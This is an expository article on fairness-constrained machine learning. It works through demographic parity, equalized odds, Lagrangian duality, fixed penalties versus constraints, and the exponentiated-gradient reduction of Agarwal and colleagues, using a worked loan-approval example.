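# Fairness-constrained learning: Lagrangian methods, reweighting and worst-group loss

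## Groups, losses and the constraints placed on them

Fairness-constrained learning trains models to be accurate while keeping the differences in how they treat groups of people within stated limits. These models mostly make or inform decisions about individuals, such as who gets a loan, a job interview or a medical referral. Ordinary training aims at accuracy averaged over everybody, and a model can do well on that average while making most of its mistakes on one small group. Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025) point out in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* that the European Union's AI Act and other laws require the removal of bias, but there is no agreement on the correct definition of bias or on how to remove it.

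### Training on the average

A classifier is a function h that takes a person's features x (income, payment history and so on) and returns a decision, 1 for yes and 0 for no. Each training example also carries a true label y, which in lending is 1 if the person repaid. A loss ℓ(h(x), y) measures how wrong a prediction is. The simplest loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, and its average is the error rate; most training algorithms use something smoother, such as the logistic loss. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the model with the lowest average loss over the n training examples:

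minimise over h: (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

A protected attribute is a recorded trait, such as sex or race, that divides people into the groups under comparison. Two numbers matter for each group: its rate, meaning the share of its members who get a positive decision, and its loss L_a(h), the average loss over its members. If group a has n_a members, the quantity that ERM minimises is

L(h) = Σ_a (n_a/n) L_a(h)

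so each group's loss counts in proportion to its size. With 800 people in group A and 200 in group B, this is 0.8 L_A + 0.2 L_B. Taking one point off group A's error is then worth anything up to four points added to group B's.

Suppose a lender can set only one income cut-off, and the best cut-off for group A is not the best for group B. One setting gives errors of 5% in A and 30% in B, or 10% overall. Another gives 10% and 14%, or 10.8% overall. A lender who minimises the average error chooses the first, although group B's error is more than twice what it would be under the second. This can happen without ill will or bad data, but only when no available model is best for both groups, since ERM would find such a model.

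Defining the groups is a choice, and the number of possible groups grows quickly as attributes are combined. The benchmark that Kliachkin and colleagues built on US Census data defines up to 5.7 billion subgroups, far more than the number of people in the US.

### A loan example

A small example will serve for much of what follows. A lender has 1,000 applicants.

| | Applicants | Would repay | Would default | Approved by a perfect classifier |
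|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 800 | 480 | 320 | 60% |
| Group B | 200 | 60 | 140 | 30% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 540 | 460 | 54% |

The features separate repayers from defaulters completely and reveal nothing else, including the group. Real features are never this clean, but this simplification lets two numbers describe everything a classifier can do: the share p of repayers it approves and the share q of defaulters it approves. Group A's approval rate is 0.6p + 0.4q, group B's is 0.3p + 0.7q, and the gap between them is 0.3(p − q). ERM gives p = 1 and q = 0, which classifies everyone correctly and approves group A at twice the rate of group B.

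Whether this is a problem depends on the definition of fairness, and the standard definitions disagree.

### Four things to hold equal or hold down

Demographic parity holds when each group receives positive decisions at the same rate:

P[h(X) = 1 | A = a] = P[h(X) = 1] for every group a

The perfect classifier leaves a gap of 30 percentage points. The gap is 0.3(p − q), so the lender can close it only by setting p equal to q, which means approving defaulters at the same rate as repayers.

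Equalized odds applies the same comparison among people with the same true label:

P[h(X) = 1 | A = a, Y = y] = P[h(X) = 1 | Y = y] for every group a and for y = 0 and 1

Repayers must have the same chance of approval in both groups, and so must defaulters. The perfect classifier meets this definition, and so does every other classifier that uses only the example's features, because a repayer in group A looks exactly like a repayer in group B.

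Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, describe two known flaws of demographic parity that are the basis for preferring equalized odds. First, demographic parity rules out a perfect classifier when the label is correlated with the group. Second, it allows careful decisions in one group and random ones in the other, provided the rates match. For example, a lender who looked up each applicant's group could approve the 480 repayers in group A and then hand out 120 approvals in group B by lot, giving both groups a 60% approval rate. On average, the lottery would approve 84 of group B's defaulters and reject 24 of its repayers, so the lender would misjudge 108 of the 200 people in group B and nobody in group A.

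*Fairness Constraints* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2017), however, argues that equal outcomes are a sensible aim when the training labels are past decisions biased against some group, such as a record of whom a firm hired. Equalized odds measured against such a record would preserve the old bias. Where the true outcome is known, the paper says equal outcomes can be a rather misleading goal, since the true outcomes may explain the difference in rates. Repayment is closer to this second case.

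Equal opportunity applies the equalized odds requirement only to people with a positive label. Repayers must have the same chance of approval in each group, but defaulters' chances may differ. This criterion suits settings where the main harm is refusing people who should have been approved.

The remaining option is to constrain the loss instead of the rate. A lender can put a ceiling on each group's loss, L_a(h) ≤ c, or limit the difference between the groups' losses. If group A's error is 5% and group B's is 30%, the lender can meet a limit on the difference by raising group A's error, and this is the only way to meet it if group B's error cannot be reduced. Raising group A's error does not help meet a ceiling of 15% on each group, because group B's error would still be too high.

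Kliachkin and colleagues work with differences in loss, because a loss changes continuously as the model changes and a rate does not. They also write equal opportunity and equalized odds as loss differences. Their version of equalized odds adds the difference among positives to the difference among negatives. As written, the two can cancel, so this version is weaker than the definition above.

### One form for most of them

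A training algorithm would need a separate derivation for each definition if they had nothing in common. Agarwal and colleagues showed that most of them are instances of one set of linear inequalities:

Mμ(h) ≤ c

Here μ(h) is a list of averages that describe the classifier's behaviour. Each entry has the form μ_j(h) = E[g_j(X, A, Y, h(X)) | E_j], where g_j is a quantity between 0 and 1, such as the decision itself, and E_j is an event, such as "the applicant belongs to group A". The event cannot depend on the classifier, though g_j can. The matrix M specifies which averages to compare, and c holds the slack, the difference each constraint allows.

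For demographic parity in the loan example, the entries of μ(h) are the approval rates μ_A and μ_B and the overall rate μ_all. Each equality becomes two inequalities, one for each direction, which allows slack. The rows of M are listed below with their values for the perfect classifier, whose rates are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.54.

| Constraint | μ_A | μ_B | μ_all | Limit | Perfect classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
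| A not too far above the overall rate | 1 | 0 | −1 | c | 0.06 |
| A not too far below | −1 | 0 | 1 | c | −0.06 |
| B not too far above | 0 | 1 | −1 | c | −0.24 |
| B not too far below | 0 | −1 | 1 | c | 0.24 |

Exact demographic parity sets every c to 0, and the perfect classifier then violates the first and last rows. The violations are unequal because group A makes up most of the data, which keeps its rate close to the overall rate. Group A's distance from the overall rate is 0.2 times the gap between the groups, and group B's is 0.8 times the gap, so the smaller group's constraint binds. A slack of 5 points in every row allows a gap of 6.25 points between A and B.

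The gap that a given slack allows between groups depends on the reference point. Kliachkin and colleagues require each group's loss to lie within δ of the mean of the group losses, unweighted by group size. With two groups, a δ of 5 points allows a gap of 10. Two published results "at 5% slack" may therefore not be comparable if they use different reference points.

Equalized odds has the same form but adds rows to M. The events become "group a and label y", and each group is compared with everyone who has the same label, so two groups give eight inequalities. Equal opportunity keeps only the four with y = 1. For a ceiling on a group's error, g_j is 1 when the prediction is wrong and 0 otherwise, the event is membership of the group, and the row of M has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

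Two well-known fairness definitions don't fit this form because they condition on the classifier's output, which would make the event E_j depend on h. Predictive parity requires that the same share of approved applicants repay in each group. Calibration places a similar requirement on scores, so that among people given a score of 70%, about 70% should repay, whichever group they belong to.

The restriction has a practical reason. A group's approval rate is the number approved divided by the size of the group, and the size of the group is fixed. The share of approved applicants who repay has the number approved underneath, and that number moves with the model. This matters as soon as a lender uses a randomised classifier, which draws one of several models by lot for each decision. Suppose one model approves 10 people, all of whom repay, and another approves 90, of whom 45 repay. Their repayment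 shares are 100% and 50%. A fair coin toss between them approves 50 people on average, of whom 27.5 repay, which is 55% and not the 75% halfway between. Approval rates do average in this way, and so do error rates, and the algorithms built on the linear form rely on it. (A fixed floor such as "at least 90% of those approved in group B must repay" can be rearranged into the linear form by multiplying through by the number approved. Equality between two groups cannot, because both shares are unknown.)

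Kliachkin and colleagues describe most fairness measures as combinations of three criteria: independence (demographic parity), separation (equalized odds) and sufficiency (predictive parity and related measures). They note that these criteria generally conflict, so a lender usually cannot satisfy all three at once. The perfect classifier in the loan example meets separation and sufficiency. If the constraints contradict each other, the guarantees that Agarwal and colleagues prove become vacuous.

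### A threshold from employment law

Experimenters choose most values of c in the research literature, but one number came from government. The US "four-fifths rule", in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), compares each group's selection rate with that of the group selected most often. Federal agencies generally treated a rate below 80% of the highest as evidence of adverse impact. Agarwal and colleagues describe the rule as a requirement, which slightly overstates its role as evidence.

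The perfect lender clearly fails the rule, since 30% is half of 60%. If group A's rate stayed at 60%, group B's would have to reach 48%. Because the rule limits a ratio, the allowed difference shrinks as approvals become rarer, from 12 percentage points when the higher rate is 60% to one point when it is 5%. The rule can still be written in the linear form, as the pair of constraints 0.8μ_A − μ_B ≤ 0 and 0.8μ_B − μ_A ≤ 0. These are linear in the rates but can be hard to train with. Zafar and colleagues considered the ratio too awkward to impose directly, because it is a non-convex function of the model's parameters, so they used a substitute.

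On 8 December 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US law against job discrimination, rescinded its nearly 50-year-old guidelines on hiring and promotion, according to WGAU's *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement* (2026). The rescission included the four-fifths rule. TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* adds that employers are still liable under the Civil Rights Act for practices with a disparate impact.

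### Three formulations, and where they act

There are three standard ways to put a concern for groups into training:

- Limit the difference: minimise L(h) among the models that satisfy Mμ(h) ≤ c.
- Reweight the examples: minimise Σᵢ wᵢ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ), with larger weights wᵢ on the examples that should count for more.
- Minimise the worst group's loss: choose the h whose largest L_a(h) is as small as possible.

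Fairness constraints and worst-group loss minimisation are closely related, and the first leads to the second once each constraint has an adjustable weight, its Lagrange multiplier. However, they don't always lead to the same classifier. In the loan example, the perfect classifier has zero loss in both groups, so the worst group's loss can't be reduced further, but demographic parity would still require the lender to close a 30-point gap in approval rates.

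Researchers usually sort fairness methods by the stage at which they intervene. Weights fixed in advance change the data, while constraints and the worst-group objective change the training. A third family adjusts the trained model's outputs without changing the model, for instance by using a different cut-off for each group.

| What the method changes | Protected attribute during training | Protected attribute at decision time |
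|---|---|---|
| The data, by fixed weights | Needed | Not needed |
| The training | Needed | Not needed |
| The finished model's outputs | Needed only to set the adjustment | Needed |

Agarwal and colleagues found that changing the data once, for use with any learning algorithm, still left substantial unfairness in the resulting classifiers. Adjusting a classifier's outputs comes with provable guarantees, but it may not give the most accurate fair classifier, and it requires knowing each applicant's group when the decision is made.

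That last condition can be a legal problem as well as a practical one. Zafar and colleagues distinguish disparate impact, where outcomes fall disproportionately on one group, from disparate treatment, where the decision itself depends partly on the protected attribute. Using group-specific cut-offs to remove disparate impact risks disparate treatment. Deleting the attribute avoids disparate treatment but often leaves disparate impact in place, because other features can act as proxies, as a postcode can for race. The usual compromise is to use the attribute in training but withhold it from the finished classifier.

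It depends on someone having recorded the attribute. At the same December meeting, the EEOC stopped requiring larger employers to report the race and sex of their workforce each year, although major companies will probably keep collecting the data, according to WGAU.

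## Lagrange multipliers and why a fixed penalty is not a constraint

Most training algorithms can only minimise a single number over all the models available to them. They have no way of refusing a model because it treats two groups too differently. The usual way round this is to let the model break the limit and charge it for doing so. Each constraint gets a price, its Lagrange multiplier λₖ, and the charges go on top of the average loss:

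ℒ(h, λ) = L(h) + Σₖ λₖ vₖ(h), with every λₖ ≥ 0

This sum is the Lagrangian. The violation vₖ(h) is the left side of row k in Mμ(h) ≤ c minus the right side, so it is positive when the model breaks the constraint and negative when the model meets it with room to spare. A negative violation lowers the Lagrangian, which rewards the model for going further than the constraint requires. *Lagrange dual problem*, a short set of notes, describes a similar case, in which a firm pays for exceeding a limit and can sell any unused part of it at the same price.

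### What a set of prices can prove

Fix the multipliers and look for the model with the lowest Lagrangian. The value it reaches is the dual function:

D(λ) = min over h of ℒ(h, λ)

D(λ) is never higher than the lowest loss a model can achieve while meeting the constraints. A model that meets them has no positive violations, so the multiplier terms cannot raise its Lagrangian above its loss, and D(λ) is the minimum of the Lagrangian over all models. Boyd and Vandenberghe point out in *Convex Optimization* that this property, called weak duality, holds for every problem, including those that are not convex. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph.

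Every choice of multipliers therefore gives a lower bound on the best constrained loss. The duality gap is the difference between that loss and the highest of these bounds. Some choice of multipliers gives a bound equal to the best constrained loss if and only if the gap is zero.

### The price of parity in the loan example

Suppose the lender's features now also reveal each applicant's group. The lender can treat repayers and defaulters differently in each group, but still cannot tell one defaulter in group B from another. The constraint requires group A's approval rate minus group B's to be at most 0, and the perfect classifier violates it by 0.30.

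Approving defaulters in group B closes the approval gap with the fewest mistakes. Each approval adds one mistake among 1,000 applicants, which raises the error by 0.001, and raises group B's approval rate by 1/200, or 0.005. It therefore lowers the penalized loss only when the multiplier exceeds 0.001/0.005 = 0.2. Rejecting a repayer in group A also raises the error by 0.001 but narrows the gap by only 1/800, so the multiplier must exceed 0.8 before this lowers the loss.

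| Multiplier | Whom the best classifier approves | Error | A's rate minus B's | Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | Repayers in both groups | 0% | +30 points | 0.30λ |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | Repayers in A, everyone in B | 14% | −40 points | 0.14 − 0.40λ |
| Above 0.8 | Nobody in A, everyone in B | 62% | −100 points | 0.62 − λ |

Group B's defaulters all look alike, so a multiplier that makes it worth approving one of them makes it worth approving all 140. A multiplier of 0.19 leaves group A 30 points ahead, and one of 0.21 puts group B 40 points ahead. No multiplier makes any outcome between these two the unique best choice.

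The dual function peaks at λ = 0.2, where the first two rows of the table give the same value, 0.06, so an error below 6% is impossible under the constraint. The best deterministic classifier that meets the constraint approves everyone in group B and has an error of 14%, so the duality gap is 8 points.

The lender can close the approval gap by choosing between two classifiers at random. If it uses the perfect classifier for 4/7 of decisions and the one that approves everyone in group B for the other 3/7, the gap is 4/7 × 30 − 3/7 × 40 = 0 percentage points and the error is 3/7 × 14% = 6%. On average, 60 of group B's 140 defaulters get a loan.

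Agarwal and colleagues apply this fact generally. Because errors and rates average across a lottery, the Lagrangian is linear in the lottery's probabilities, and the duality gap disappears. Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018) proved in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* that with m constraints the lottery needs at most m + 1 models, so the lender needs at most two. Algorithms that adjust the multipliers during training can find such lotteries. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that some users will still prefer a deterministic classifier, even if it is less accurate or modestly violates the constraints.

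### Why an idle constraint has a price of zero

Once the lender accepts lotteries, the multiplier of 0.2 also measures how fast the error falls as the constraint loosens. If the lender may leave an approval gap of 5 points, group B's rate only has to reach 55%. That takes 50 approved defaulters instead of 60, and the error falls from 6% to 5%, or 0.2 points for each point of gap allowed. Boyd and Vandenberghe derive the general rule that where the best loss changes smoothly with the limit, the multiplier is the rate at which the loss falls as the limit loosens. Economists call this a shadow price. In the example in *Shadow Prices and Lagrangian Duality*, it is what a firm would pay for one more unit of a raw material.

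When the best classifier satisfies a constraint with room to spare, the multiplier is zero, just as a firm would pay nothing for more of a material it already has left over. Suppose the lender is allowed an approval gap of up to 35 points. The perfect classifier's gap is 5 points below that limit, so its Lagrangian is 0 − 0.05λ. Any positive multiplier makes the bound negative, so the best multiplier is 0.

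The same holds whenever there is no duality gap. The loss of the best model that meets the constraints then equals the highest value of D. That value is at most the model's Lagrangian, which is at most its loss, so all three are equal and the charges add up to zero. No charge is positive, so each one is zero. For each constraint, then, either the model sits exactly at the limit or the multiplier is 0. This is complementary slackness. When a lender has constraints for dozens of groups, a positive multiplier identifies a constraint that limits the model.

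### When a fixed penalty does work

A developer who picks λ in advance and minimises the Lagrangian once is using a fixed penalty. This can work well in a convex problem. For example, suppose the problem is to minimise (x − 2)² subject to x ≤ 1. The penalised version, (x − 2)² + λ(x − 1), has its minimum at x = 2 − λ/2. Raising λ from 0 moves the minimum continuously from 2 towards the limit of 1, which it reaches at λ = 2.

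Farina (2025), in *Lagrangian duality*, proves the general result. If the loss and the constraints are convex and some point meets every constraint with room to spare, there are finite multipliers at which the constrained optimum also minimises the Lagrangian. Other points may minimise it too. Farina gives a linear problem where the correct multipliers make the Lagrangian zero everywhere, so every point is a minimiser. The loan example with lotteries has a similar tie. At a multiplier of exactly 0.2, the Lagrangian is 0.06 whatever share of group B's defaulters the lender approves, so minimising it does not single out the 3/7 that meets the limit. A strictly convex loss, such as the squared one above, rules out these ties.

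### The case against fixed penalties

Training a neural network is generally a non-convex problem. *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) argues that fixed penalties are then often the wrong default for non-negotiable requirements. Its first premise is that the penalised and constrained problems are no longer equivalent without convexity, so a correct penalty may not exist.

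Their example is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε. The cosine falls as x grows, so the solution is the largest allowed x, arcsin ε. For ε = 0.6 this is about 0.64, where the cosine is 0.8. The penalised version minimises cos x + c sin x, which is concave, so its minimum is always at one end of the interval. The function equals 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2.

- If c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where the sine is 1 and breaks the limit.
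- If c is above 1, the minimum is at 0, which meets the limit with a great deal to spare but has the highest cosine available.
- If c is exactly 1, the two ends tie.

Setting the penalty weight to the correct Lagrange multiplier, ε/√(1 − ε²) = 0.75, does not help. The penalised function, cos x + 0.75 sin x, then has zero slope at the constrained solution, arcsin ε, but that point is its maximum, 1.25. The dual function, min(1, λ) − 0.6λ, peaks at 0.4, half the true answer of 0.8. As in the loan example, a lottery attains this bound. Choosing π/2 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise gives an average sine of 0.6 and an average cosine of 0.4.

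Wei and Niethammer (2020), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front*, argue that fairness problems may well have a non-convex trade-off curve, and that almost all fairness methods that act during training minimise error plus λ times unfairness. Minimising this sum can reach only the trade-offs on the curve's convex hull, and where the curve is non-convex it may return only models that strongly favour either accuracy or fairness. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) raises the same objection to weighted sums of two fairness measures. Ramirez and colleagues add that a developer can't check for the problem beforehand, because that requires knowing the curve near the constraint's limit, which means solving the constrained problem.

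Wei and Niethammer extend their objection to the method of Agarwal and colleagues, but the objection applies only to single models. That method trains randomised classifiers, and randomising between models fills in the non-convex parts of the trade-off curve.

It also applies only to weighted sums, not to every objective with fixed weights. Wei and Niethammer's remedy, Chebyshev scalarisation, minimises the larger of two weighted terms instead of their sum, and it can reach every optimal trade-off. In the cosine example, weights of 3/7 on the cosine and 4/7 on the sine give x = arcsin 0.6. A developer would still have to search for those weights, because neither weight specifies the limit.

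The plainest Lagrangian method, which updates the multiplier during training without damping, also fails on the cosine example. When Ramirez and colleagues used it, x oscillated or got stuck at one end of the interval. They had to damp the multiplier's updates to recover arcsin ε at every limit they tried. The damping is equivalent to adding a squared penalty on the violation, which turns the top of the arch into a local minimum.

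### The cost of finding the right coefficient

The second premise is that a limit takes less effort to choose than a penalty coefficient. A developer can state the desired result directly as a limit, such as "at most 5 points", but a coefficient sets only how heavily the penalty is weighted relative to the training loss, and the developer has to train a model to see what result it gives. *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization* (Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues, 2022) had raised this objection to penalties that make networks sparse, meaning that most of their weights are zero.

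Ramirez and colleagues repeated one of that paper's experiments. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits with at most 50% of its weights active, and searched for a suitable penalty by repeatedly halving the search range. They needed seven full training runs to get within a percentage point of the target, at 50.5%. Staying under the target was easier than hitting it. The second of the two starting runs left 25.3% of the weights active and had a training accuracy of 99.97%, compared with 99.99% for the final run.

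Their other experiment shows that overshooting can be harmful. A linear classifier had to sort 400 points into two classes while keeping the average predicted probability of class 0 at or above 70%. Ramirez and colleagues tried 20 values as fixed penalties, then tried the same values as step sizes, which set how fast a Lagrangian method changes its multiplier.

| Method | Values that hit the 70% target | Average probability | Training accuracy |
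|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty, coefficient 1 | None of the 20 | 54% | 99.5% |
| Fixed penalty, coefficient 2.15 | None of the 20 | 75% | 74% |
| Lagrangian method | 15 of the 20 | 70% | 84% |

The multiplier settled at 1.83, between the two coefficients in the table, and Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search might well find a penalty that works. The experiment is therefore evidence that penalties are harder to tune, but not that no good penalty exists. Updating the multiplier made each run about 5% slower here and under 2% slower in the sparsity experiment, which adds far less time than an extra run would take.

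With only one or two coefficients, searching is quite manageable. Agarwal and colleagues tried a grid of fixed multipliers for two groups, training one classifier for each value and keeping the best. The grid sometimes missed the lowest disparities on the training data, but on test data it very closely matched their method with moving multipliers. With four groups the grid needs three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalized odds. Ten values in each dimension would mean 1,000 training runs for the former and a million for the latter. Barthakur and Chamon (2025), in *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints*, likewise find tuning by trial and error ineffective for even a moderate number of requirements. (They also note that sufficiently rich models can regain much of the convex theory under mild conditions, a result that matters for neural networks.)

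### Accountability, and the replies

The third premise of Ramirez and colleagues is that a penalty makes a requirement easy to weaken without anyone noticing. Raising a limit from 0 to 5 points visibly changes the problem, whereas lowering a coefficient has the same effect but looks like routine tuning. If the developer then reports only accuracy, the gap that the model leaves may never be disclosed. In the loan example, 140 people would lose their loans if the coefficient moved from 0.21 to 0.19.

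This argument seems right about how requirements get lost, but it is more about reporting than optimisation. A lender can publish a limit, train with a penalty and reject every model that violates the limit. Ramirez and colleagues accept that the level reached under a penalty can be measured, but object that the penalised problem doesn't specify a level to compare it with.

They also raise and answer several objections. They recommend a penalty for quantities that are preferences with no natural threshold, because the problem doesn't justify a hard limit. They accept that penalties are simple and often good enough, but reply that an acceptable trade-off can still violate the requirement. They acknowledge that constrained training is difficult, since it can oscillate and needs extra settings, but argue that training a neural network with a penalty is just as non-convex and only moves the difficulty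 into choosing the coefficient. A constraint met on the training data may also fail on new data, but a penalty has the same problem.

Their criticism also leaves out an older kind of penalty, which penalizes violations but doesn't reward slack. In the loan example with lotteries, any such penalty with a coefficient above 0.2 produces the 6% mixture, because the lender gains nothing by pushing the approval gap below zero. In the cosine example with ε = 0.6, any coefficient above 2 gives the right answer. The coefficient only has to be large enough, which is much easier to arrange than an exact value. The drawback, as Cotter and colleagues explain, is that applying the penalty requires checking whether the model currently violates the constraint, which takes a pass over the whole dataset. That rules out the fast small-batch updates on which most large-scale training depends.

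## Constrained learning as a game solved by weighted training

The lender's best classifier under the parity constraint chooses at random between two models. No fixed value of the multiplier determines the probability of choosing each model, but a training procedure can find these probabilities by changing the multiplier as it runs.

This procedure is easiest to understand as a zero-sum game in which a learner picks a model h and an opponent picks the multipliers λ. The learner's loss and the opponent's gain both equal the Lagrangian, ℒ(h, λ). The learner tries to minimize this value by looking for a model that makes few errors and avoids violating constraints with large multipliers. The opponent tries to maximize it by raising the multipliers on whatever constraints the learner violates.

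A saddle point is a pair of choices where neither player gains by changing only its own choice. In the loan example, it consists of the 4/7 to 3/7 lottery and a multiplier of 0.2. At that multiplier, the learner loses 0.06 with either model in the lottery and at least that much with any other. The lottery leaves no approval gap, so the opponent gains 0.06 at any multiplier.

### Playing the game on the loan example

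The multiplier starts at 0. In each round, the learner picks the model with the lowest Lagrangian, and the opponent then adds 0.5 times that model's approval gap to the multiplier. This is plain gradient ascent, since the gap is the slope of the Lagrangian with respect to the multiplier. When the multiplier is 0.20, the two models tie, and the learner picks the one that approves everyone in group B.

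| Round | Multiplier | Whom the learner approves | A's rate minus B's | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Repayers in both groups | +30 points | 0 |
| 2 | 0.15 | Repayers in both groups | +30 points | 0.045 |
| 3 | 0.30 | Repayers in A, everyone in B | −40 points | 0.020 |
| 4 | 0.10 | Repayers in both groups | +30 points | 0.030 |
| 5 | 0.25 | Repayers in A, everyone in B | −40 points | 0.040 |
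| 6 | 0.05 | Repayers in both groups | +30 points | 0.015 |
| 7 | 0.20 | Repayers in A, everyone in B | −40 points | 0.060 |

The multiplier then returns to 0 and the sequence repeats, so neither player settles on a choice. Every model the learner picks leaves a large gap in one direction or the other, and a lender who kept only the latest model would still have that problem. But the perfect classifier appears in four of the seven rounds and the other model in three, so using the model from a randomly chosen round for each decision gives the lottery that closes the gap at an error of 6%.

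Averaging works in general when one player always gives the best reply and the other has low regret. A player's regret is how much more it would have earned per round by sticking to the best single choice. Against these seven models, the opponent would have earned 0.06 a round with any fixed multiplier. By moving the multiplier, it earned only 0.21 in total, or 0.03 a round, because it always reacted one round late. Its regret is therefore 0.03.

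Write Q̄ for the lottery over the learner's past models, λ̄ for the average multipliers and r for the opponent's regret. For every model h and every permitted λ,

ℒ(Q̄, λ) ≤ average payment + r ≤ ℒ(h, λ̄) + r

The left inequality follows from the definition of regret. The right one holds because the learner's reply in each round gave a Lagrangian value no higher than h would have. Both rely on the Lagrangian being linear in the lottery's probabilities and in the multipliers, so averaging either one, with the other fixed, averages the Lagrangian's value. Setting λ to λ̄ shows that the learner can't lower the Lagrangian by more than r by switching to another model. Replacing h with Q̄ shows that the opponent can't raise it by more than r by switching multipliers. The averages are therefore a saddle point to within r.

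In the loan example the average multiplier is 0.15, not 0.2. The learner could respond with the perfect classifier and lower its objective from 0.06 to 0.045, a reduction of 0.015. More rounds don't help, because the sequence repeats. A step of 0.05 would bring the long-run average to 0.195 and shrink the possible reduction to 0.0015, but the multiplier would take 14 rounds to exceed 0.2 for the first time.

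### The exponentiated-gradient reduction

Agarwal and colleagues play this game with many constraints at once. They call their method a reduction because it turns a constrained problem into a series of ordinary weighted training problems. Each constraint k has a running score θₖ, which starts at 0, and the opponent has a total budget B to divide among the multipliers. A round goes as follows:

1. Turn the scores into multipliers: λₖ = B exp(θₖ) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(θⱼ)).
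2. Train the model with the lowest Lagrangian at these multipliers.
3. Average all the models and all the multipliers so far.
4. Stop if neither player could gain more than a tolerance ν by moving away from the averages.
5. Otherwise, add η times each constraint's violation to its score, where η is the step size.

The 1 in the denominator acts as a dummy constraint that no model can break, and its share of the budget goes to none of the real constraints. With four real constraints, each multiplier therefore starts at B/5. The exponential compounds repeated violations, so a constraint that the learner keeps breaking soon takes up most of the budget.

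The second step is where weighted training comes in. For fixed multipliers, the Lagrangian is a sum of separate contributions from each example, so every applicant has one cost for being rejected and another for being approved. Finding the model with the lowest total cost is cost-sensitive classification. For demographic parity, the costs for an applicant in group a are

rejecting: 1 if the applicant would repay, otherwise 0

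approving: (1 if the applicant would default, otherwise 0) + λₐ/pₐ − Σ_b λ_b

Here pₐ is group a's share of the data. λₐ is the multiplier on the constraint that group a's approval rate not be too far above the overall rate, minus the multiplier on the constraint that it not be too far below, so λₐ can be negative. The term λₐ/pₐ is larger for small groups because one approval changes a small group's rate more. The last term, a sum over all groups, accounts for each approval's effect on the overall rate.

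Only the difference between each example's two costs affects which model is best. The learner can therefore label each example with its lower-cost decision, weight it by the size of the difference, and train as usual.

In round three of the loan example, the multiplier on the gap between A and B was 0.30. Group B's distance from the overall rate is 0.8 times that gap, so the equivalent multipliers here are λ_B = −0.375 and λ_A = 0. They lower the cost of approving anyone in group B by 1.5 and raise the cost of approving anyone in group A by 0.375. The table gives the label and weight of each kind of applicant in the first three rounds.

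| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayers in A | Approve, 1 | Approve, 0.81 | Approve, 0.63 |
| Defaulters in A | Reject, 1 | Reject, 1.19 | Reject, 1.38 |
| Repayers in B | Approve, 1 | Approve, 1.75 | Approve, 2.50 |
| Defaulters in B | Reject, 1 | Reject, 0.25 | Approve, 0.50 |

By round three, the labels of group B's defaulters have flipped. Any learning algorithm that accepts example weights can do this step unmodified, without information about the groups or the definition of fairness. The weights change from round to round instead of being fixed in advance.

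Checking the stopping rule requires each player's best reply to the other's average strategy. The opponent's best reply is to put the whole budget on the most violated constraint, or to set every multiplier to 0 if no constraint is violated. Finding the learner's best reply takes one more weighted training run. After the seven rounds above, the opponent could gain nothing by switching to its best reply and the learner could gain 0.015, so the procedure would stop at a tolerance of 0.02 but not at 0.01.

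### How many rounds, and how close to the limit

Agarwal and colleagues prove that after t rounds neither player can gain more than

B log(|K| + 1)/(ηt) + ηρ²B

The first term shrinks as the rounds go on. The second depends on the step size and never shrinks, much like the repeating sequence in the loan example. With η = ν/(2ρ²B), the algorithm stops within

4ρ²B² log(|K| + 1)/ν²

rounds. The symbols are:

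- ρ, the furthest that any available model can be from any constraint's limit, on either side (at most 2 for demographic parity and equalized odds)
- B, the cap on the sum of the multipliers
- |K|, the number of constraints, which is four for demographic parity with two groups
- ν, the tolerance, with log the natural logarithm

For two groups with ρ = 2, B = 10 and ν = 0.01, the bound is nearly 26 million rounds, each with at least one training run. That many rounds would be impractical, but this is a worst case and the stopping rule can end the run much earlier. The bound's scaling is more informative than its value. Halving the tolerance ν quadruples the bound, while going from two groups to four adds only about 37%.

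The cap also affects how well the constraints hold. On the training data, the lottery's error is within 2ν of the best possible under the constraints, but it can exceed each limit by up to (1 + 2ν)/B. To see why, suppose that its worst violation is v. The opponent could put the whole budget on that constraint and collect Bv on top of the lottery's error. Near a saddle point, that total can be at most 2ν above the error of the best lottery that meets the constraints. Two error rates differ by at most 1, so Bv is at most 1 + 2ν. (On new data, sampling error adds a further term.)

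With B = 10 and ν = 0.01, this bound allows a violation of 10.2 points, which is useless if the limit is 5 points. Guaranteeing a violation of at most one point requires B = 102 and about 100 times as many rounds. The 1 in the bound is often very pessimistic, though. In the loan example, the two errors can differ by at most 0.06, so the same B and ν guarantee a violation of at most 0.8 points.

Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues (2019), in *Differentially Private Fair Learning*, describe B as controlling a trade-off between fairness and running time. They built a version of the algorithm that adds noise in every round, so that the model reveals little about any one person's recorded race or sex. A larger B requires more rounds, and more rounds require more noise, so raising B can reduce accuracy as well as increase running time.

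### Tests on four datasets

Agarwal and colleagues tested the reduction on four datasets, training on 75% of each and measuring results on the rest.

| Dataset | Examples | Prediction | Protected attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 | Income above $50,000 | Sex, or sex and race combined |
| COMPAS | 7,918 | Reoffending | Race |
| Law school | 20,649 | Passing the bar exam | Race |
| Dutch census | 60,420 | Prestigious occupation | Sex |

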